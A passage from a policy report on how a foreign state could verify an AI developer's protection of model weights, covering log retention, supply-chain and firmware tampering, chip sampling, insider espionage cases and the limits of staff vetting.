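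The records of a quick theft may also expire before inspectors arrive. If inspectors visit once a year and a thief copies the weights on a random day between visits, they have about a 25 percent chance of arriving in time when logs are kept for 90 days. With the 30 days that Microsoft normally kept, the chance is about 8 percent. If the logs are the only evidence, the chance of detecting the theft can be no higher than this. This is the easiest weakness to fix, because an agreement could require developers to keep logs for longer than the interval between inspections. Mandiant already recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year.

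Keeping logs for longer does not help with events that nobody recorded. Routers and firewalls have little storage and cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that investigators often find little evidence on such devices to confirm an intrusion. Mandiant has also seen intruders target hypervisors, the programs that let one physical computer run many virtual ones. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can copy a virtual computer's entire disk without logging in to that computer. If a developer kept its weights on that disk, a complete and accurate record of logins to the virtual computer could contain no trace of the theft.

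Intruders can also alter the records, as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon did. Mandiant advises companies to send logs immediately to a separate central store and to set an alarm for when a log unexpectedly stops. This makes it harder for an outside thief to erase the evidence, but a dishonest host that controls the store can still tamper with the logs.

An honest host can therefore certify only that it found no sign of a breach in certain records and systems between certain dates. A verifying state should insist on those details, because without them it cannot tell a host in the State Department's position from one in the Commerce Department's. It would also have to avoid penalising hosts for looking. A developer that monitors its systems well will find and report more intrusions than a careless one, so it may look less secure. Techdirt's *Salt Typhoon Hack Keeps Getting Worse*, a strongly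 opinionated article, relays a second-hand claim that telecommunications companies told employees to stop looking for evidence of the hackers. Sanctions on hosts that have been robbed could likewise discourage AI developers from looking for breaches, as well as from reporting them.

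## What can an on-site inspection not see in hardware and software?

An inspector who reads a log on a developer's server has to trust the server that displays it. The display depends on several layers of hardware and software, and someone who has altered a lower layer can make the layers above it look normal. The alteration often happens before the equipment or code reaches the developer, as in a supply-chain compromise, where an attacker tampers with a supplier's product and the developer unknowingly installs it.

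| Layer | What it does | Why tampering is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and updates | Supply ready-made code, and new versions of it, to other programs | A program may rely on hundreds of libraries by strangers, and they change constantly |
| Compiler | Translates the source code that people write into the binary that a machine runs | People review source code, but hardly anyone reads binaries |
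| Firmware | Starts the machine and runs parts such as disks and network cards | It is stored on the parts themselves, so reinstalling the operating system leaves it in place |
| Management controller | Lets administrators restart or reinstall a server from a distance | It is a separate small computer that the server's operating system cannot see into |
| Chip | Carries out the instructions | An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and examining them closely destroys the chip |

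In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, the malware blocked the update and displayed a message that the update had succeeded. An inspector who checked the version number on the screen would have seen the expected one. Inspectors would have to read the memory of each server's controller with their own equipment to get a reliable answer.

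### Why clean source code can produce a tampered program

A developer could let inspectors read the source code of its security software. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this would not be enough. He imagined a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will find the trick.

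So Thompson added a second change. The compiler also recognises when it is translating its own source code, and inserts both changes into the new copy. The attacker can then delete them from the source, which leaves the source code of both programs clean, but every compiler built with the old one still contains the secret way in. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and warned that the same trick would be harder to detect in lower layers, such as the instructions built into a processor.

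*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect such a compiler. Inspectors who have the suspect compiler and have read its source code compile that source with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. This produces a new compiler whose binary differs from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way. The new compiler should still behave as the source code prescribes, so the inspectors use it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the result should match its binary bit for bit. A mismatch may indicate tampering, or only a harmless difference such as a date stamp.

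Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and tested it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which is widely used in industry. The second compiler may have faults, as long as it does not contain the same trick. Compiling must give the same result every time, the test machines must not have been tampered with, and the inspectors must be right that the source code is harmless. They also need access to that code. Nvidia keeps part of the source code secret for the compiler that developers use with its AI chips, so inspectors would need Nvidia's help as well as the developer's.

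Reproducible builds extend the idea to other software. Programmers remove everything that makes a binary vary from one machine to another, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A host state and a verifying state could each compile a program on their own machines and compare the results without trusting each other. This would expose tampering on one side's build machine, but not malicious code in the source or a tampered compiler that both sides use, which Wheeler's test is meant to detect. The two states would also have to establish, through attestation, that the developer's machines run the binary they compared.

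### SolarWinds and xz

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the company's network by September 2019. They planted a program on the machine that compiled Orion. When a build began, this program swapped in an altered source file, then put the original back, so SolarWinds' programmers saw only their own code. SolarWinds signed the altered software with its genuine certificate and began sending it out in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

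FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, was one of the victims and discovered the attack in December 2020, nearly nine months after the first malicious update. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion to Orion. An inspector visiting another customer that summer would have found current, properly signed software from a reputable supplier, which is what security auditors normally look for.

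A reproducible build would probably have exposed the tampering, since anyone who compiled the original source would have got a different binary from the one shipped. But Orion's source was secret, so outsiders could not compile it.

The xz backdoor got past a different defence, public review of source code. xz is a free, open-source compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes in 2021, gradually won the trust of the volunteer who maintained it and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the download package but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally look.

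Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's speed when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and published his findings about five weeks after the release, before the backdoor had spread much beyond test versions of Linux. A reproducible build would not have helped, because everyone who compiled the package would have got the same backdoor. Comparing the package with the public repository would have revealed the extra script, but someone would still have had to understand what it did.

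### A poisoned library at OpenAI

On 11 May 2026 an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free libraries for building web applications. An outside researcher spotted them within 20 minutes, according to TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that TanStack acknowledged its internal alerts had missed the attack.

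Without stealing anyone's password, the attacker got code into the automated system that builds TanStack's packages and took a publishing credential as the system created it. The malicious packages therefore came with valid signed records of where and how TanStack had built them. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for such records, acknowledged that these records were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. The records accurately described what the build system had observed, but the attacker's code was running inside that system. SLSA argues that its stricter level, which isolates builds from one another, addresses this weakness.

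The malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI and copied some credentials from internal code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them. It had already replaced its certificates for Mac apps in April, after the system that signs those apps downloaded a different library, which North Korean hackers had poisoned.

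OpenAI wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had "found no evidence" that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The Hacker News turned this into a statement that none of those things had happened. A diplomat who read only the news report would have thought OpenAI had ruled them out, when it had only reported finding no evidence of them.

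The attack came to light quickly partly because it was indiscriminate. Anyone could download and examine the packages, and security companies watch for such attacks. An attacker who sent an altered package to a single developer would give outsiders nothing to examine. Human approval is also a weak defence if an intruder controls the accounts that give it. In October 2026, hackers used stolen access tokens both to submit and to approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to connect to AI models (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

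### Britain's long examination of Huawei

The UK spent more than ten years examining the products of one foreign supplier, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei, with better access than treaty inspectors are likely to get. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on what the centre examined.

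The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and required them to hold the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. They worked with Huawei's source code and tested equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. Every year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on all of this, most fully in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

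The HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government in its *2016 Annual Report* that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, and it used the same phrase in 2019.

One reason was that Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only part of its source code to send to Banbury. When Huawei redelivered all the code in 2017, every new package contained more code than the old one. The centre had therefore been evaluating products using incomplete source code, including in years when the board was satisfied.

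The other main difficulty was matching the source code that the centre read to the binaries that British networks ran, which Huawei had compiled in China. To do this, the centre had to compile the source itself and get an equivalent binary. By July 2018 it had managed this for one of four pilot products, and no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools gave different results from the same source. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the centre was examining the code that British networks ran. It added that even a perfect match would not show that the code was secure.

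The code the centre did read was poor. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined a safe function so that its name called an unsafe one, which would mislead a reviewer who went by the names. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But a deliberate flaw can look just like a mistake, and would be hard to pick out among so many.

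The inspectors learned most when they chose what to look at. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing outside components and evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some that were unsupported and had known vulnerabilities.

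The NCSC saw the discovery of these problems as a sign that the arrangement was working. It argued that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, the centre later found a vulnerability "of national significance", which was fixed before anyone could exploit it.

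Matching builds to source code also proved feasible. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* says Huawei supplied eight product builds in 2020 that the centre could link to their source, and promised the same for all the network products it sold in the UK from that December. By then the centre had been open for ten years, and the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

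American sanctions then changed where Huawei could get its components. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared it could no longer give sufficient assurance about them. The government later ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since wound up the oversight board.

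Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling to British operators, and the centre could keep a product in its own building for as long as it needed. Inspectors at an AI developer would face software that changes daily and equipment from many suppliers, most of whom would have no duty to help them. The task would be easier if they examined only the machines that hold the weights and those machines ran as little software as possible. They could also require the management controllers to run OpenBMC, firmware whose source code is public, and compile it themselves.

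### Taking chips apart

To check whether a chip has been altered, inspectors can grind it down, photograph its layers and compare the images with the design. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips with 40 deliberate discrepancies between chip and design. They found 37 and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features. Current AI chips have much smaller features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the automatic comparison of a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. The comparison also requires the manufacturer to hand over the true design.

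Since this destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share f of the chips has been altered and inspectors pick n of them at random, their chance of picking at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a developer with 100,000 chips and a sample of 300, that gives:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
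| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

At 2025 prices, 300 H100 chips would cost about $9 million, which a large developer could afford. Imperfect imaging makes little difference when tampering is widespread. If 1,000 chips are altered, using a method that recognises 37 out of 40 alterations, rather than all of them, lowers the chance of detection only from 95 to 94 percent. However, a larger sample does not help find alterations that the method never detects.

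The inspectors have to pick the chips themselves, because a dishonest host would offer them good ones. They could also buy the same model anonymously on the open market, which would reveal tampering at the factory but not on the way to a particular customer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted parcels of network equipment, added surveillance devices and sent them on to the chosen customers.

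Sampling also cannot settle an allegation about a few devices. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found nothing malicious. Bloomberg stood by its report but did not produce an altered board.

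Inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips, worth about $3 billion, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000. A host state that wanted to hide forbidden training runs by altering its chips would probably have to alter thousands, so a modest sample would likely reveal the tampering. But a thief may need only one altered machine with access to the weights, and a sample that size would almost certainly miss it.

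## How are insiders recruited, and how are they caught?

An insider does not need to alter a chip or poison a software library, because the developer has already given them a badge and a login. Inspectors also have less to examine, since a recruited employee may look like any other until the theft, and sometimes afterwards. The most detailed recent case at an AI developer began at OpenAI in autumn 2026 and has not yet gone to trial.

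### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September.

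According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

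After the arrest, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company could not have learned much from the recorder. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports that the recorder's contents were encrypted and that OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card.

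On 23 November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many of them about possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date, made AI transcripts of some and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership.

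If prosecutors are right, some of the recordings appear to be older than the installation of the recorder that OpenAI found behind the television. Prosecutors also say that someone used a chatbot account associated with the arrested employee's wife to ask how to build such a recorder, but only from 24 to 30 September, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The earliest recordings therefore probably came from another device. Dating the compromise from the recorder behind the television would have put its start up to four weeks too late.

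The recordings do not contradict OpenAI's statement, which covered weights, code and customer data but not conversations. But a foreign official reading the statement in October could easily have taken it as an assurance that Alfozan had obtained nothing of value, even though executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and the company's technical progress.

Investigators found the recordings on the suspect's own computer. A host state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors search its engineers' personal devices, so inspectors in OpenAI's offices would probably have learned only about the recorder.

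Nobody has shown publicly that Alfozan gave the recordings to anyone. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, but have left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyer says that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he gave investigators access to his phone. In a motion for his release, the lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

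Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held in October, when the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount. On 24 November, Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", Tse said, as Holcman reports in *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted $1 million bail after judge questions evidence* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and a hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The dispute is about whether Alfozan would flee before his trial, so resolving it will not establish what he did with the recordings.

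### Files at Google and accounts at Twitter

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in its data centres. According to the indictment, he uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. He got the files past Google's monitoring by pasting their contents into a notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. He was also working secretly for two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he would appear to be at work.

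Google did not notice the engineer's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had kept no copies. Later that month, Google learned that he had told investors in Beijing he was a start-up's chief executive. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads from the previous year. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and later found more than 500 confidential files in his personal accounts, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024).

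If inspectors had visited in mid-December, Google could have told them about one recent incident and an employee's plausible explanation for it. Google later found the rest because it still had records of uploads that had ended seven months earlier. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would not have had those records.

Twitter was warned about a suspected insider by people outside the company. Prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, of looking up the private data of 6,000 users for Saudi officials between May and November 2015, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had told Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi Arabia was grooming him. Twitter questioned him and examined what he had opened. It found no evidence that he had passed data to the Saudi government,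 but dismissed him. He left for Saudi Arabia within days of learning of the investigation, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*, and has never stood trial.

Prosecutors did not charge him until 2019. They also charged his colleague Ahmad Abouammo. Prosecutors said Abouammo had received $300,000 and a luxury watch, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. If an inspectorate had asked Twitter in early 2016 whether anyone had given its users' data to a foreign state, the company could honestly have answered that it had investigated a suspect and found no sign of it.

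### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Intelligence agencies have dealt with insiders for longer than AI companies have, and they vet and watch their staff more closely. Even so, three of the best-known American spies went between nine and 21 years before they were caught.

| Spy | Employer | Began spying | Arrested | What led investigators to the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | 1985, after more than 20 years there | 1994 | The CIA was losing its Soviet sources, and his bank deposits followed meetings with a Soviet diplomat |
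| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 1979, three years after joining | 2001 | The FBI bought his file from a former Russian intelligence officer |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | 1984, the year before joining | 2001 | Intercepted Cuban communications fitted a colleague's earlier suspicion of her |

Inspectors who visited the CIA every year while Ames was spying would have made eight or nine visits without finding him, unless they had a method the CIA lacked. The CIA knew by 1986 that something was badly wrong, because the Soviet Union was arresting and executing its sources. It still took nearly eight years to arrest Ames, and in that time he passed two polygraph tests and bought a house for $540,000 in cash. After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew there was another spy, but for years it suspected an innocent CIA officer.

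The losses told the CIA that somebody was betraying it, whereas a developer might get no such signal after a theft of its weights.

The record also leaves out spies who retired undetected, just as Mandiant's dwell times leave out intruders whom nobody found. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but no count supports that ratio.

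Ames and Hanssen both offered their services to Moscow. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the US Defense Department, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, found that two thirds of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 had volunteered. Volunteers are harder to catch early, because there is no recruiter's approach for a colleague to notice or for the employee to report. Checking people when they are hired also has limits, since Ames and Hanssen became spies only later, and Montes's employer hired her when she was already one.

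Montes often memorised documents at work and typed them up at home instead of carrying papers out. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so an insider stealing them from an AI developer would have to copy the file. But the insider could instead give an outside hacker a working login, or memorise how the developer trained the model and describe it to someone outside.

The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them is a spy. As an illustration, if each person had an independent 0.5 percent chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one did would be about 6 percent with 12 people and about 63 percent with 200. Cutting the access list therefore reduces the risk more than a modest improvement in detecting spies would, and inspectors can check the length of the list.

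### How recruiters approach people

OpenAI was warning its staff about recruitment before Alfozan's arrest. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. OpenAI has also told employees that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. It asks them not to wear the company's logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

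Past cases include all of these approaches and others. Ames sold secrets to pay his debts. Montes took almost no money, and spied because she opposed American policy in Latin America. A fellow student had introduced her to Cuban intelligence.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, recruited Clayton Lonetree through a love affair when he was a Marine guard at the American embassy in Moscow in the 1980s. His lover, a Soviet woman who worked at the embassy, introduced him to a KGB officer. He confessed to an American official in Vienna in 1986.

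A government can also recruit someone by threatening relatives who live under its control. In 1939 German agents did this to William Sebold, a German-born American who was visiting his mother in Germany. He pretended to agree, reported them to an American consulate and then worked for the FBI, which arrested 33 members of a spy ring.

Lonetree and Sebold came to light because they spoke up, Sebold before he had betrayed anything and Lonetree only afterwards. Staff training is meant to encourage people to speak up, but it is much less useful against volunteers, who offer their help without being approached.

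Inspectors could confirm that a developer runs such training and count the recruitment attempts its staff report, but the count would be hard to interpret. A developer with no reports might have attracted no recruiters, or its staff might be too frightened or too well paid to mention them.

### When a job offer is a recruitment

Job offers are the hardest approach to judge, because companies everywhere try to hire AI engineers and most offers are genuine. Recruiters for intelligence services can copy the early stages exactly. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines, to give a talk, and paid his travel costs and a $3,500 fee. One of his hosts was Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who used a false name. Xu didn't ask for specific technical information until several months later, and by then the engineer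 was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Until Xu asked for the information, the trip looked much like ordinary academic travel. The engineer may not have known whom he was dealing with, so an interviewer in the summer of 2017 might have heard only an honest account of an enjoyable visit to a university.

Flight instruction can give similar cover. American prosecutors allege that Daniel Duggan, a former Marine pilot, helped train Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012. The Straits Times' *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted* (2026) reports that investigators noticed him through his emails to Su Bin, who was recruiting Western former military pilots and was convicted of hacking in an American court in 2016. Duggan is still fighting extradition from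 Australia.

Alfozan's contacts could also fit either explanation. He had said on a podcast that he wanted to gain experience in the United States and eventually return to Saudi Arabia, and he was a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. A member of the royal family urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative, writing that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, he agreed but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. Plenty of engineers working abroad have similar plans, and governments building an AI industry have good reason to call them home. The contacts look suspicious mainly because of the recordings.

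Investigating everyone who hears from a foreign employer would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 of a developer's employees hear from one in a year, and an intelligence service has recruited five of them. If investigators correctly identified 80 percent of the recruits and cleared 90 percent of the others, they would flag four recruits and about 50 innocent people, so more than 90 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

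Many recruited insiders would probably be foreign nationals, whom the leading American AI companies employ in large numbers. If a developer treated every offer from an employee's home country as a warning sign, foreign employees would have a reason to stop reporting offers, and the developer needs those reports to catch the few offers that come from spies.

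## Can a foreign state audit the vetting of laboratory staff?

Recruitment is hard to spot while it is happening, so organisations with secrets also vet people, which means looking into their backgrounds to decide whether to give them access. A host state might offer its vetting as evidence that a developer's staff are not passing weights to anyone, and a verifying state would then want to know how far to rely on it.

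### What a government clearance involves

An applicant for an American security clearance fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which runs to more than 100 pages. It covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and some mental health history. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and other records, and may interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbours. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the process can also include fingerprinting, a review of social media and a polygraph test, and that lying can have legal consequences. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines, including financial problems, foreign influence and allegiance to the United States.

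The government keeps checking people after it clears them, mainly through automated searches of criminal, financial and similar records. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the lessons of personnel security to AI systems, explains that this is necessary because vetting happens before an insider is trusted, and the risk they pose can change afterwards, sometimes quickly.

### What a private developer may do

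A developer cannot obtain security clearances for its staff on its own. According to RAND, the applicant must need classified information for official duties, and a government agency must sponsor the application. The usual commercial check covers only criminal records and past employment, Gekker and colleagues write, so it would not reveal heavy debts or meetings with a foreign intelligence officer.

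*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard aimed at RAND's highest security level. Under it, every employee would complete a "Private SF-86", which the company would check using sources it can lawfully consult. The company would sort jobs into five tiers by access, and interview the employee and referees for the top two. It would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. But Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that developers may need the government's help.

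The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to run background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

American employers also face legal limits that government investigators do not. A 1988 federal law stops most private companies from giving job applicants polygraph tests, and disability law restricts questions about mental health. *HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether AI models follow American employment law, quotes a federal rule against citizenship requirements that have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

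In California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

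A government can impose restrictions that a company could not lawfully adopt on its own. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. It notes that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

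### What an auditor could check

An auditor could read the developer's vetting policy and then test whether staff follow it. The auditor could choose vetting files at random by number and check that each contains every required document, while a host official covers the names. If 59 files chosen from a large set were all complete, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the files in the set were incomplete. If 5 percent or more were incomplete, a sample of 59 would pass less than 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

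The share of staff vetted is harder to establish because the developer supplies the staff list. A company that claims to have vetted all 200 people with access may have left out contractors, cleaners or the administrators who can give themselves access. The auditor would need to build a separate list from door badges and computer accounts, then match it against the vetting files.

A foreign audit of staff vetting would expose a developer that barely vets anyone, but it would not show whether investigators had done their work properly. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, a contractor that carried out background checks for the government, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations as complete without the required quality reviews. The alleged practice lasted more than four years, and a former employee sued to expose it. As USIS's customer, the government had every right to inspect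 its work, while a foreign auditor could expect less access.

### Secret files and closed records

The most important evidence about an employee may be in the files of the host's counterintelligence service. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed American agencies to build partnerships with AI developers, which could include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give the developer only a recommendation about access. An auditor at the developer's offices would then find the recommendation but not the reasons for it.

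A host that disclosed the reasons for its vetting decisions might expose an informant or an intercepted message, and would reveal whom it suspects. If the verifying state had recruited one of the developer's engineers, its auditors could use the engineer's vetting file to find out whether the host knew. An honest host therefore has as much reason to refuse as a dishonest one, so a refusal is weak evidence that the host is hiding a breach.

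Privacy and employment laws protect much of the remaining material. Lawmakers could change these laws for a treaty, and Just Security already proposes that Congress override some of California's procedures for a few sensitive jobs. But employees might still object. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can make a developer less attractive to talented people, and few researchers with other offers would want a foreign government to read about their debts or medical treatment.

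The auditor could not repeat the background checks either. Foreign officials who questioned an engineer's neighbours would look like spies, and local police and banks would have no reason to answer them. The host also controls the records, so a dishonest one can give one of its intelligence officers a false career, with a genuine passport and a former employer who confirms the story.

The host has a similar problem with staff who grew up elsewhere. American investigators have few ways to check what a Chinese police station or university tells them about an applicant. If China were the verifying state, its government would hold records that the American vetters lack, but the United States probably would not trust China's judgment of which engineers are reliable.

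### What a recruiter could do with the files

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled most federal background checks at the time, disclosed that hackers had stolen records from the investigations of 21.5 million people. The records included completed SF-86 forms, with details of people's finances, relatives and foreign friends. American officials blamed China, which denied involvement. The hackers copied the files in the summer of 2014, but the agency did not discover the intrusion until the following April.

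The CIA kept its own vetting records, so an American diplomat with no file in the stolen data might be a CIA officer. The agency reportedly withdrew several officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

An AI developer's files would cover far fewer people, but anyone who stole them would know that many of those people had access to the weights. An inspectorate that kept copies would therefore give spies a new target. The host could make auditors read the files on its premises and leave without notes. But an auditor could easily remember that one of 12 people with access had large debts and a mother living abroad, and an intelligence service would need little more to try to recruit that person.

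### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

If the host let auditors see everything, they would learn what the vetters knew, but the vetters can be wrong. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, in which an examiner judges from physical reactions such as breathing and pulse whether someone is lying.

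The examples assume an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Examiners can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most spies, or a high one, to spare innocent people.

| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies among those who fail | 0.5% | 5% |
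| Spies among those who pass | 0.02% | 0.08% |

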